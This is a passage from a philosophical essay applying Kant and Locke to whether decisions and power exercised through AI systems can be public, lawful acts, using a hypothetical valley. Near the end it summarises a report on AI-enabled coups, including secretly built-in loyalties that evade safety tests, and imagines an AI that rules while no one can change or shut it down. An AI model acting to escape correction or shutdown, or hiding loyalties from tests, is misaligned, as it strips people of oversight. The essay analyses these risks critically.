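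Provisional territory still has some protection. Kant says that an invading army may levy contributions, for which it should give receipts, but may not plunder individuals, because their state waged the war and they did not (6:348). He calls such plunder robbery, which implies that Ana's property has some standing even against foreigners. The victors also may not divide up a defeated country, even an unjust enemy's, because its people cannot lose their original right to unite into a commonwealth (6:349). A people's standing as a state therefore seems more secure than its borders, much as Ana's right to her body is more secure than her right to her field. A right that holds within the valley may be nearly all Ben's daughter needs, since she has always had more trouble with Ana than with anyone in the hills. But Tomas lost his pasture because of that right, and he still has no court in which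 to challenge her.

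## Whether a decision made by an AI can be a public act

People in the valley have remedies that Tomas lacks. When Clara, the road commissioner, sends Ben's daughter a tax bill, the daughter can ask which law authorizes it and appeal to a court. Clara is about to retire, her office is behind, and the legislature is thinking of buying an AI system to help. The valley would remain lawful in every other respect, but if software decides what Ben's daughter owes, it is no longer obvious that the bill is the valley's act.

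### Advice, decisions and rules

Much depends on the legal effect the legislature gives the system's output. The system could advise, for example by marking tax returns that look wrong for Clara's successor to check. It could also decide cases under rules the legislature has enacted. The deputies would set the rates and exemptions, the system would apply them, and its bill would bind Ben's daughter unless a court set it aside. Or the system could make the rules, if the legislature enacted a road tax but left the rates and exemptions to the system.

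The same program could do any of these jobs, and its advice can become a decision without any change in the law. If Clara's successor gets three hundred marked returns a day and signs a demand for each, he decides very little. The Dutch tax authority, for instance, used an algorithm that learned to flag possible fraud to help check childcare-benefit claims for most of the 2010s. According to Cofone's *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, the algorithm rated some families as riskier because of characteristics such as dual nationality. The civil servants who reviewed the flagged claims were not told the reasons for a score. More than 26,000 families were wrongly accused as a result.

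These decisions could still be public acts despite their errors, since an official who makes a mistake within her mandate still acts for the state. The treatment of dual nationals is worse than a mistake if it denied them equal standing. The reviewers' ignorance of the reasons for a score is a separate problem. An unexplained score, like an anonymous tip, may give an official a reason to look at a file, but if she finds nothing in it and accuses the family anyway, she has not used the judgement her office requires.

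### What two courts decided

In March 2026 the Israeli Supreme Court ruled on a case in which an official had relied on an AI system to find out what the law was. As law.co.il's *Israeli Supreme Court Imposes Duties on Organizations Using AI* (2026) reports, the father of a boy with a disability had asked the municipality of Ramat Gan for transport between his home and his son's school. The education department refused, citing a Ministry of Education circular that an AI system had made up.

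Kant compares government to a practical syllogism in which the law is the major premise, and here there was no such law. But the department had the power to decide the request, so on a Kantian view its refusal was a faulty public act that a court could correct. The court imposed duties of transparency and human oversight on authorities that use AI. According to one passage in the judgment, an authority may not base a decision almost entirely on such a system's output while the system's reliability is in doubt. The passage does not settle whether an authority could do so with a reliable system.

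An earlier Dutch case concerned SyRI (System Risk Indication), a separate system from the childcare algorithm. SyRI combined data from several government databases to identify people who might be committing fraud with benefits, allowances or taxes. It had a statutory basis, and its role was advisory, since its reports only marked people as worth investigating. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, mainly because the system lacked transparency. Neither the people concerned nor the court could check how it selected people. The court held that the legislation had no binding effect.

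The court accepted fighting fraud as a legitimate aim and did not forbid the state to use algorithms for it. It left open whether a SyRI report was an automated decision under European data protection law, and it did not consider whether such a report could be made in the citizens' name. So the judgment shows that a statute may fail to make a system lawful, at least under a convention that limits what legislatures may do, but it gives little support to the claim that no statute could make such a system lawful.

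### Whether anyone acts in the citizens' name

Dorfman and Harel (2024), in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, a chapter of their book, do make a claim of that kind. They argue that decisions made by AI algorithms cannot count as public decisions. The steps are roughly these:

1. The value of some decisions depends on who makes them and how, as well as on how good they are.
2. Public decisions are of this kind, because their legitimacy depends on their being made in the name of all.
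3. A decision is made in the people's name only if they can discuss and debate it publicly, and only if it meets the conditions of transparency, "particitability" (apparently, that the public can take part) and challengeability.
4. AI decisions often fail these conditions, or do not meet them well enough.
5. The source of the failure is structural, so we should not expect it to pass as the technology improves.

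They conclude that extensive use of AI in public institutions distances people from decisions and undermines their authorship of them.

The word "often" makes the fourth step weaker than the conclusion, which rules out AI decisions in general, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that the failure is structural. It also matters whether the conditions apply to each decision or to the system of government as a whole. If each decision had to meet them, most of what human officials do would fail. Nobody in the valley debates Ben's daughter's tax bill, and her neighbours take no part in calculating it, even when Clara does the work. Dorfman and Harel judge the system as a whole, so they can say that people take part by electing deputies and debating the tax law. But then the valley could also debate whether to use the software, publish how it works and let people appeal against its bills.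 Dorfman and Harel could answer that a human official belongs to the community and can take up its arguments when she makes a decision, whereas people can only argue about the software from outside.

Their argument depends on the perspectives that citizens actually have, so it is not quite Kant's. Kant's text suggests a simpler objection. He defines a person as a subject whose actions can be imputed to him, and says that nothing can be imputed to a thing (6:223). He also defines a judge or court as the natural or moral person authorized to impute actions with legal force (6:227). If an AI system is a thing, it cannot be a judge, however good its verdicts are. Applying these definitions to AI is an inference, since Kant was not thinking of machines, and it assumes that no AI system is a person.

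The definition may still allow an AI's decision to be a public act, because a "moral person" can be an institution. A court consists of several people acting under rules, and its verdict belongs to the court even if a clerk drafted it. Similarly, no official decides each change of a traffic light, but drivers have to stop at red because a public authority put the light there under law. The act we impute to the valley is adopting the light and its timings. If that is enough, an automated tax bill can be the valley's act even though no official looked at it.

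Unlike a traffic light, however, an AI system may have to apply a rule that requires judgment. Suppose the road tax exempts "land not in use", and Ben's daughter left her field fallow this year to restore the soil. Somebody has to decide whether fallow land is in use. If the system treats it as in use and charges her, the valley has adopted the procedure that produced this result but may never have considered the question. The objection from imputation is most plausible in cases like this one.

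### Reasons and working knowledge

A common objection in democratic theory is that an official should give reasons that connect the law with the facts of the case, in terms the person affected can understand and dispute. Many AI systems instead judge a case by its statistical likeness to others. Suppose one marks Ben's daughter as a trespasser because most people with forty goats and a house by the river have grazed them illegally at some time. This might be a fair reason to send a warden to look, but not to fine her.

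A Kantian can accept that conclusion without a theory of democracy, because Ben's daughter has an innate right to be beyond reproach for what other herders did (6:237–238). The objection does not apply to every automated decision. If a camera photographs her goats eating Ana's barley, a system that fines her relies on a fact about her. A warden who fined her because "herders are all the same" would be open to the same objection as the software.

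Her other difficulty may be that nobody can say how the system reached its result. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that a political community must be able to find out whether those who govern it do so legitimately and with proper authority. This requires explanations that ordinary citizens can follow, but not technical accounts of the model. On this view, Ben's daughter needs to know which law authorizes the bill, which facts it relies on and who can change it. She does not need the model's numerical settings, just as she would not need a scan of a judge's brain to understand a ruling.

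A judge may write reasons that did not move him. An appeal court cannot inspect his motives, so it asks whether the written reasons justify the verdict under the law. It could ask the same about an explanation that software produced. But when a judge's reasons fail that test, the court can send the case back, and a judge has to think again and answer for the result. An official has to have the same responsibility for the software's decisions, or nobody answers for its explanations.

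In *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, Frost (2024) regards a public administration as a community of practice whose members know more than they could write down in rules. They learn by working together, arguing about cases and correcting one another. They also deal constantly with elected representatives, who supervise them and learn from them which policies are going wrong. Frost thinks these exchanges give an administration its best chance of following the public's varied and changing view of its interests. Machine-learning models, by contrast, sort people into fixed categories and find correlations between those categories, without taking part in any of these exchanges. Frost expects this problem to remain even if engineers overcome bias and opacity.

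After ten years in her office, Clara knows that the farms by the marsh flood every spring, so their owners pay late, and that the old exemption for flooded land no longer covers the right fields. She lets the owners pay in June and tells a deputy that the law needs changing. If software issued correct bills on the first of April instead, people might never notice that the exemption is out of date.

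Frost is a neo-republican, so her main concern is freedom from domination. On her view, this freedom requires public power to track the public's own view of its interests. Kant's test does not require that, so a Kantian could accept everything she says about Clara's knowledge and still hold that the April bills are binding. Frost herself speaks of an impoverished publicness, which suggests that publicness is reduced rather than lost. She also admits that human administrations are often biased or captured by private interests, and claims only that machine learning undermines a potential they have. Her account fits predictive models, such as fraud scores, better than it fits systems that can exchange arguments with officials in ordinary language. A valley that kept a few experienced people to read complaints and talk to the deputies could also preserve some of the potential she describes.

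### A statute that authorizes a procedure

Defenders of automation can point out that officials already do much of their work mechanically. If the law charges two coins for each cart, Clara multiplies the number of carts by two, and nobody wants her to use her own judgment. Her result is a public act because the law gives it that effect. It is hard to see why the valley's authority should disappear when a machine does the calculation. The legislature could even require Clara to choose between two equally good road companies by drawing lots, so the law can make the outcome of a procedure binding without anyone judging the case.

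*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) extends this idea to systems that do more than arithmetic. Its premise is that people accept legal rule because they can see law as their own, made and revised by institutions that speak for them. It proposes that a public body adopt the rules that bind an AI model, publish them with reasons, and renew or amend them through public procedures. For government uses, a statute or an agency's rulemaking could do this. Developers would then build the rules into the model's instructions and safeguards, and auditors could check the model's behaviour against the rules. Although the proposal does not start from Kant, a Kantian can use it because the legislature would be authorizing a general procedure in everyone's name.

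Translating the law into software is a weak point. Suppose the deputies exempt land not in use, and the company that builds the system treats a field as in use if aerial photographs show a crop in two of the last three years. Ben's daughter then pays because of a test that no deputy voted on. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that the outside experts who build such systems often make substantive policy decisions without having gone through any process that entitles them to. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. On their account, it gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over pretrial detention that had previously belonged to the state.

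Stone and Mittelstadt report that the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disagrees. He argues that AI creates no new need for justification where it is used within systems that are already coercive, or where it does not make coercion more pervasive. They reply that a change in either the parties or the kind of power creates a new relation that has to be legitimated. A Kantian should side with them about the photographs, because although the state was already entitled to tax the field, the company has added a rule about what counts as using it. The deputies, or the commissioner if the law lets her, can remedy this fairly simply by considering the rule and adopting or rejecting it. But if a model learned its categories from thousands of old cases, there may be no stated rule for them to consider.

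Legal doctrine may also be an obstacle. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality* (Bateman 2019) points out that public law assumes a decision-maker who can understand complex legal texts, respond to changing circumstances and give clear reasons. When a statute gives a power to "the commissioner", courts expect such a person to use it. Language models can now produce a plausible reading of a statute in seconds, so the part of this objection that concerns ability has lost some of its force. But a plausible reading may refer to a law that does not exist, as with the invented circular in Ramat Gan. A legislature could change the doctrine by naming the system in the statute, if it also specified how courts should review the results.

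### Accuracy and authority

An accurate system could also apply the legislature's law to Ben's daughter more faithfully than a human judge does. A judge may be tired, dislike herders or have private views about taxation. If the law has a clear answer and the system finds it more often than he does, her case depends less on one man's choices. This should appeal to Kantians, who object to dependence on private judgement.

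How to measure the accuracy is less clear. *Artificial intelligence at sentencing* asks when an algorithm performs well enough to replace human judgement in criminal sentencing, and argues that the most obvious criteria fail on ethical grounds. The road tax raises a similar problem. A system that agreed perfectly with past judges would reproduce their prejudices. Testing it against the correct legal answer requires someone to say what that answer is, and people want courts because they disagree about it. This is no problem where the legislature has simply fixed a rate, and there the case for the software is good. Where the statute says "in use", a claim of ninety-nine per cent accuracy may mean only that the software agrees with whoever marked the test.

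Applying Kant's three problems to AI is an inference, but it helps show what even a very good system would contribute. Cameras and automatic fines could assure Ben's daughter and Ana that each will keep off the other's land, perhaps better than three wardens on foot. Software that treated like cases alike and answered at once could settle disputes that now wait a year for a hearing. Together these would go a long way towards solving the assurance problem and some way towards solving the indeterminacy problem. None of this would explain why the software's answer binds anyone, for the same reason that an unerring arbiter could not make Ana's fence bind Ben. If a rich farmer installed the same cameras and sent out the same fines, nobody would have to pay him.

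Stone and Mittelstadt draw a similar distinction without relying on Kant. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they separate the question of who may hold a power from the questions of how that person uses it and for what ends. Being fair, accurate, expert or efficient does not explain why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, may set someone's bail. Unlike Kant, they think different kinds of power may need different justifications, so consent might be enough for some automated systems while others need democratic authorization.

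So a statute has to supply the authority, and on the most plausible Kantian position it can do so for a system that decides cases under enacted rules. The statute would have to specify what the system may decide, and some public body would have to adopt the choices its builders made while building it. Ben's daughter would also need someone to appeal to who can reverse the result without relying on the same software. Dorfman and Harel would still object that such a bill is not made in her name.

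The appeal court is the hardest office to automate on Kantian grounds. Kant says that a people judges itself through fellow citizens chosen to represent it, by which he means a jury (6:317). On this view, a verdict is something citizens have decided about one of their own, so software could not replace them, whatever the statute said. A strict reading would also count against courts that have only professional judges, though few people doubt that those courts are public. It may be enough for citizens to have the last word. Software could then decide most cases, as long as anyone who objected could appeal to a human court with the time and information to disagree with it.

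### A system that makes the rules

If the legislature enacts that the system sets the road tax, a statute still authorizes every bill. But the deputies have not decided who pays or how much, so Ben's daughter cannot find in their law a rule they willed for everyone. Locke held that a legislature may not transfer its power to make laws, because the people did not give it the authority to pass that power on (§141). Kant gives legislative authority only to the united will of the people (6:313). Neither view rules out letting a commissioner fill in details. The deputies may let the system revise the charge per cart each year within limits they set, just as they might link it to the price of gravel. But they must decide for themselves whether herders should pay more than farmers.

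The deputies could ask the system for a draft and vote on it. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) recommends something similar. It accepts that AI can help us understand what people want and evaluate policies, but holds that the final decision rests with the people, so algorithms should assist political decision-makers, not replace them. The deputies would then be tempted, like the commissioner with three hundred returns, to approve what they had not read. A vote on a nine-hundred-page draft that nobody has read is lawful in form, but it is doubtful that the deputies have judged anything.

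Someone might reply that the system could represent the people better than deputies do by predicting how everyone would vote. In Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise", a computer questions a single citizen and works out from his answers how the whole country's election would have gone. For Kant, even an accurate prediction would only show what many private people want. It would not show whether the valley's people could will the same rule for each other, and it would not protect herders against a farming majority. *Rousseau's "General Will" and AI* adds a worry that Kant did not have, that dependence on AI may erode people's capacity to form a will, individually or together. This would matter more to Rousseau, who wanted citizens to make their laws in person, than to Kant.

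Kant accepts laws made by a king, which creates a difficulty, because a good AI system might be more reliable than most kings at making laws to which a whole people could agree. A Kantian can answer that a king is a person and can be responsible for his laws. But many subjects of such kings had no way of holding them responsible, so for them the difference would have been slight. A stronger answer is that Kant accepted such kings only until something better was possible. He says that every true republic is a system representing the people, in which all the citizens, united, act through their deputies to protect their rights in the people's name (6:341).

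If a legislature had really handed over its power, the valley would therefore be, at best, like a people under a lawful king. Ben's daughter might still have to obey, as Kant thought subjects must under an imperfect constitution. But the valley would have gone back from a republic to something Kant regarded as a stage on the way to one. How far back would depend partly on whether the deputies could still repeal the delegation and write their own tax law.

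## Whether power held through AI can be public

The valley's deputies chose the software that calculates its road tax, and they can get rid of it. But AI may also give power to people whom no legislature chose, or free an official from the colleagues who used to hold him to the law. Even when the AI seems to be in charge, the will that governs usually belongs to whoever controls the system. Lazar (2024) points out in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that a person's relation to a company or a bot has so far always been ultimately a relation to other people, since somebody runs the company and somebody designs or deploys the bot, though he allows that generative AI may change this. So we can usually ask the person who controls the system what Ben asked Ana about her fence.

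Lazar does not want to abolish such power, because he thinks people can exercise it properly if they aim at justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and have the authority to hold it. A Kantian would stress the last condition, because on Kant's view only the community that lives under a power can give anyone the authority to rule with it.

In four imaginary cases, the holder of the power has a different source of authorization, different rules to follow and a different judge.

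| Who holds the power | Who authorized it | What binds the holder | Who settles disputes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a company whose AI runs a market for millions | its customers, by accepting its terms | terms that it can change | the company |
| a governor whose AI has replaced independent officials | voters, who gave him an office under law | laws that only his own systems carry out | a court that depends on those systems |
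| either of them, under a new statute | the legislature | the statute | a court with its own staff |
| an AI that nobody controls | nobody | rules that it made itself | the AI |

How we judge these cases depends on what we think the state of nature lacks. A Kantian thinks it lacks security, judges and a will that can bind everyone. On what we can call the guards-and-judges view, it lacks only security and judges. A Lockean thinks that people may enforce their own rights and hire others to do it. We infer the verdicts below from these positions, since Kant, Locke and Nozick did not consider such cases.

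### A company that sets terms for millions

Suppose Ben's daughter sells her cheese through an online market with forty million customers. The market's AI system ranks the sellers, sets their fees, closes accounts and rules on complaints. One morning it moves every seller without a refrigerated van to the last page of results, and she loses half her income.

A Kantian need not call this coercion. Like the customer who came too late for the baker's last loaf, she has lost the use of something that belonged to someone else. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* counts ranking speech and filtering job applicants as governing, but Kant's notion of governing is narrower. The market comes closer to governing in his sense when the system decides that she owes a buyer two hundred coins and takes them out of the money it holds for her. She agreed to such decisions when she joined, so the contract can support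 them as long as she can take disputes about it to court. If its terms prevent that, the company's decision is no more binding on her than Ben's was on Ana when he took her sheep.

The company is not quite in Ana's position, though, because it could not exist without public law. Williams argues in *Kant Incorporated* that private contracts cannot create a corporation, because a contract binds only the people it names, whereas a corporation outlives its members and owes debts that they do not. When the Dutch East India Company began, under a public licence of 1602, its leading merchants signed for its loans and had to repay them if funds ran short. Later, company officials signed instead, and the merchants no longer risked their own money. Williams calls this scandalous by the standard of innate equality, since it lets some people bind others without bearing the matching liability. He concludes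 that a corporation must have its own purpose, one that can be justified to the public, so that nobody can use it merely for private ends. Kant lets the state dissolve bodies such as knightly orders at any time, provided it compensates those still living (6:324).

Some legislature has authorized the market to exist, but that does not authorize the market to rule, any more than registering Ana's field allowed her to police the valley. Williams thinks the problem is milder with companies than with states, because companies do not govern everyone in a territory by coercive laws, and people can usually leave. But leaving will not help Ben's daughter much if all the buyers are on that market. If the company in effect decides who may trade, a Kantian will want the legislature to make the rules for those decisions.

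On the guards-and-judges view, the company could solve the problem itself by setting up a good enough board. Meta's Oversight Board is a court-like body with its own charter. It gives reasons for its decisions on what people may post and hopes to set precedents. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues that such imitations of law can help justify how a platform uses its power but don't explain why the platform should have it. Someone who wants only reliable rules and impartial judges doesn't need that explanation.

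A Lockean can also approve of the company, because the sellers accepted its terms. Like Nozick's dominant association, it gains no new rights by growing. But Simmons would count the sellers' acceptance as consent only if they could reasonably have refused, and a cheesemaker with no other way to reach buyers could not have.

Some companies also write principles for their AI models. Anthropic calls its list a constitution and trains its model Claude by rewarding answers that fit it. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) thinks this makes the model's general principles easier to examine, though people still cannot see how it reaches a particular decision. He also finds a "political community deficit" because the company drafts the document alone. It is therefore asking the public to trust it with political choices, and the principles do not come from the arguments of any self-governing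 community.

Abiri calls this drafting unilateral, and a Kantian will agree. But by legitimacy Abiri means a widespread belief that power is rightful, and such a belief does not answer Kant's question. If everyone in the valley came to admire the company's principles, its power might be legitimate in Abiri's sense, but for Kant their admiration would only be many private opinions. Abiri's later *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* cites a study in which respondents in China thought policies, including online censorship, more legitimate when they had a legal form, even without rights or independent courts behind it. Abiri takes the finding as a reason to put AI into legal form, but warns that form without substance is fragile. To a Kantian, the finding shows that people may accept a power that does not act in their name.

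### Promises that are not law

Companies can also promise to limit themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agrees to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. An internal team is to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor is to assess them, and a committee of the company's board is to receive the reports.

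Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it creates no legal requirement, imposes no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it provides no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

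The accord has since become more specific. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), on 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies met on 3 December and set deadlines. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by 31 January too. CNA mentions no consequence for missing a deadline.

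Kant says that a state of nature can contain societies compatible with rights, such as households, but that no law of reason requires people to join them (6:306). The accord resembles these societies because the companies did not have to join it and wronged nobody by doing so. Unlike people in a state of nature, the companies remain under ordinary law, and Congress can turn the accord into a statute. But until it does, the accord adds nothing that Ben's daughter could enforce if she lived in the United States. If an auditor found a fault and the company ignored it, she would have no complaint under the accord, because nobody has promised her anything that a court would recognize.

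The president's signature does not change this, because signing something is a public act only if the official uses a power that the law gives to the office. Trump used such a power on the same day, in an executive order telling the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Unlike that order, the accord on safety binds no one.

On the guards-and-judges view, the accord may still do some good, because an honest auditor would give people more assurance than a company's own word, even though the company hires the auditor. A Kantian can welcome that assurance too, but the companies can withdraw it, and the public did not set its terms.

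### An official who no longer needs officials

Suppose the valley elects a governor, Otto, to head its executive. He finds the wardens and tax clerks slow and replaces them with AI systems that take instructions only from him. He changes no laws, and the court still hears cases, but it now relies on his systems to enforce its verdicts.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organization Forethought, explains why this should worry people even if Otto behaves well. Anyone who wanted to seize power, or to keep it illegally, has always needed help from other people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that need. The report describes leaders who openly replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them, and developers who secretly build in a loyalty that safety tests fail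 to detect. It also considers a small group that keeps the most capable systems for itself and uses them to plan, persuade or attack computer networks. The report forecasts what more advanced AI could do and is not evidence that such a coup has happened. Its reasoning about refusal does not depend on the forecast, because it concerns what rulers have needed until now.

Even before Otto abuses his power, a Kantian can point out that the new systems treat whatever he says as an order. When he ordered a warden to take five goats from Ben's daughter, the warden could ask which law allowed it, because her powers came from her office and Otto could direct her only within the law. With the new systems, the difference between his official decisions and his private wishes exists only in his own mind. This is close to what Kant means by despotism.

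Kant wants others to be able to check the ruler. The legislature may dismiss him (6:317), and the people's deputies may refuse what the government demands (6:322). If Otto's systems guard the assembly hall and collect the taxes, he can ignore both and obey the law only when he chooses. A perfectly obedient machine might still seem to be Kant's ideal official, because Kant says in his essay on enlightenment that an officer must not argue on duty about whether an order is useful, though he may criticize it afterwards as a scholar writing for the public (8:37). But the officer obeys a superior who is himself subject to law.

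Otto also acts wrongly on the other two positions. On the guards-and-judges view, he has made people safer from each other but left them with no security against him. Locke mocked people who would protect themselves from polecats and foxes and think it safe to be eaten by lions (§93). He also allowed a people to resist a ruler who betrays their trust (§222). AI threatens Locke's remedy more than Kant's, because Locke relied on subjects having both the right and the ability to rebel, while Kant denied that they have the right.

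### Systems under public law

Suppose the deputies act while they still can. They pass a statute requiring Otto's systems to refuse any order that falls outside his legal powers and to report it to the assembly. No single person may change the systems' instructions, and the court gets its own wardens. The statute also sets rules for deciding who may sell on the market, and lets sellers appeal to the court.

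On a Kantian view, power under this statute can be public, at least towards the people of the valley, if the systems also meet the conditions for AI in a lawful office. This holds even though Otto and the company still run the systems, because their powers now have limits that they did not choose and that someone else can enforce.

Abiri makes a similar proposal for the models themselves. The public would write a constitution for AI through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations, and developers would have to train their models on it, whether governments or companies use those models. He also proposes AI courts, whose rulings would give developers worked examples. He presents this as a thought experiment that assumes AI will transform relations of power and that training a model on written principles works as its developers claim.

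A Kantian would care more about who adopted the constitution than about how many citizens helped to write it. It could be law if a legislature adopted it, but it would be a private document if nobody with the power to make law did. For companies whose systems affect the public, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* would also accept industry codes under a regulator's supervision, or rules from city governments and professional bodies. An industry code is the most doubtful of these by Kant's standard. It could pass if the regulator had legal authority to reject or rewrite it, but not if the regulator merely received a copy.

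In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) argue that a statute is not enough. Drawing on early modern Protestant political thought, they hold that the people and their representative institutions must authorize any algorithm that performs a public function. Under their proposal, local bodies such as tribal governments and tenants' councils could reject an algorithm within their own domain, and individuals could refuse systems that intrude on their conscience. They also warn against mistaking compliance for authority. They argue that Meta follows European data rules because it earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe and faces large fines, so its compliance does not show that it accepts Europe's right to make those rules.

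A Kantian agrees that the power needs authorization but denies that everyone has a right to refuse it, since Ben's refusal did not release him from the duty to accept a court. The herders might still have a good case for a say of their own if the farmers always outvoted them.

Someone who holds the guards-and-judges view would accept the controls on Otto, but may see no need for the deputies to write the market's rules if its arbitration was already fair. A Lockean would accept limits on Otto, who works for the public, but would object that the deputies have overridden an agreement between the company and its customers. This objection is strongest for customers outside the valley. Most of the forty million customers have never voted for a deputy there, so a statute that set the terms for all of them would impose a unilateral will on most of them.

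States have authorized companies to rule outsiders before. Kant condemned how Europe's commercial states, whose trading companies operated under public charters, treated the peoples they visited (8:358–359). A Dutch or English charter gave a company no authority over people in Asia. Likewise, a government's permission seems to give an AI company no authority over the users of its models abroad. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* suggests a common set of rules for the most widely used models, to which each country could add its own. One country would then decide less on behalf of the others, but someone would still have to write the common rules.

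The statute will also do little if the deputies cannot tell whether a system follows it. If only the company's engineers can find out, the valley needs inspectors with the right to examine the system and the skill to understand what they see.

### Whether states have a better claim

Otto and the company could reply that the valley's people have no standing to criticize them. The valley's government may have begun with a warlord, and its land law keeps Tomas, the shepherd from the hills, out of a meadow without giving him a vote. Slenzok and Trzcionka would add that the deputies are also a small group deciding for everyone else.

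Kantians say the government of the warlord's daughter had authority because of how it made and applied law, despite the conquest. To be consistent, they must say the same if a company took over the valley with drones instead of two hundred men, and its heirs set up a legislature and courts that could rule against them. The people would owe the new state what they owed the daughter's. Kant's theory gives no reason to treat power as permanently private just because it began with AI.

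AI might make that change less likely. A warlord's daughter needs soldiers to stay, farmers to pay taxes and people to trust her judges, and one way to win their cooperation is to bind herself by law. If machines did all the work, she would gain less from doing so. This is a conjecture about motives, and a ruler might still prefer lawful government for its own sake. But it gives people a reason to put AI systems under law early, while rulers still need their cooperation.

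The reply about outsiders is partly right. The valley's law does bind Tomas unilaterally, and on a Kantian view its claim against him is only provisional. But the valley can act in the name of a people who have a way to change its law, whereas the company sets its terms only in its own name. Someone who isn't persuaded that deputies can act for everyone will think this difference matters little, and can reasonably prefer whichever treats people better.

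### An AI that rules well and answers to nobody

Finally, suppose that over thirty years the software that ran the valley's water supply has also taken over the work of the wardens and the courts. The deputies have stopped meeting. Nobody owns the system, and nobody can change it or switch it off. It publishes general rules and keeps to them. It reviews complaints, often reverses its decisions, and settles the ownership of grass and goats more fairly than the old judges did.

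On the guards-and-judges view, the valley lacks almost nothing. Ben's daughter has only the system's record to assure her that it will keep acting this way, but she had little more assurance with human officials. A Lockean would approve of some of what the system does, because if anyone may enforce the law of nature, it is hard to object to something that does so accurately. But the system also taxes people and makes rules about water that natural law does not contain, and a Lockean would reject these because nobody has consented to them.

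On a Kantian view, the system's power is not public whether the system is a person or a thing, but the reasons differ. If it is a person, everyone in the valley lives under one person's will, as they would under a kind master. If it is a thing, it has no will, so Ben's daughter can hardly be subject to its choice, and it might limit her freedom no more than a flood does. But like a flood, it cannot put anyone under a duty. When the system announces that the grass is Ana's, Ben's daughter would be foolish to graze her goats there, but the announcement does not give Ana a right to the grass. In that case the valley has returned to a state of nature, though one with unusually helpful conditions.

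The people of the valley would then still have a duty to enter a civil condition with one another. They could elect deputies again and begin by adopting all the system's rules. If the system accepted the changes they later made to those rules, it would be working under public law. If it stopped them from making changes, it would be hindering their freedom, even if its own rules were better.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion about a superintelligent authority by a different argument. He tests a limited version of such an authority against six conditions, including accountability and the governed people's ability to correct it or shut it down. It fails four of them for structural reasons. Better institutions might limit how far its powers spread and help the arrangement withstand shocks. But Rost thinks we would need new theories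 to explain how citizens could judge reasons they cannot follow, or escape domination by something that will always be more capable than they are. A legislature can supervise a central bank because it can roughly judge the bank's work, whereas a superintelligent system would understand its supervisors much better than they understood it.

Rost's argument draws on several theories of legitimacy and concerns an enormous gap in ability. Kant's objection would apply even to a system that was no cleverer than Clara and made only decisions a schoolchild could follow, if nobody had authorized it and nobody could overrule it.

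According to the objection from results, none of this matters if the valley is well governed. Rost discusses the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate when people act better on their own reasons by following it than by deciding for themselves. Ben's daughter has reason to keep off other people's land and to save water in a dry year, and the system tells her how to do both. Rost replies that Raz's test works only where people can still judge the authority's performance. People in the valley can partly do this by counting thefts and measuring harvests, but they cannot compare their lives with what they would have been under other rules.

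Kant argues that whether a government is rightful does not depend on its people's happiness, but this will not persuade someone who cares most about happiness. A better reply is that people disagree about which results are good. More barley may mean less pasture, and if the system settles how much of each the valley should have, the herders have to live with a decision they had no chance to discuss.

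This reply is weaker when nobody doubts which result is better. If the deputies' return meant that many people would die in the next drought, it would be hard to tell their families that lawful authority came first. But the people of the valley could ask the system for advice and still make the decision themselves. The drawback of governing themselves would then be the harm they did when they ignored good advice, which might be small in most years and terrible in a few.
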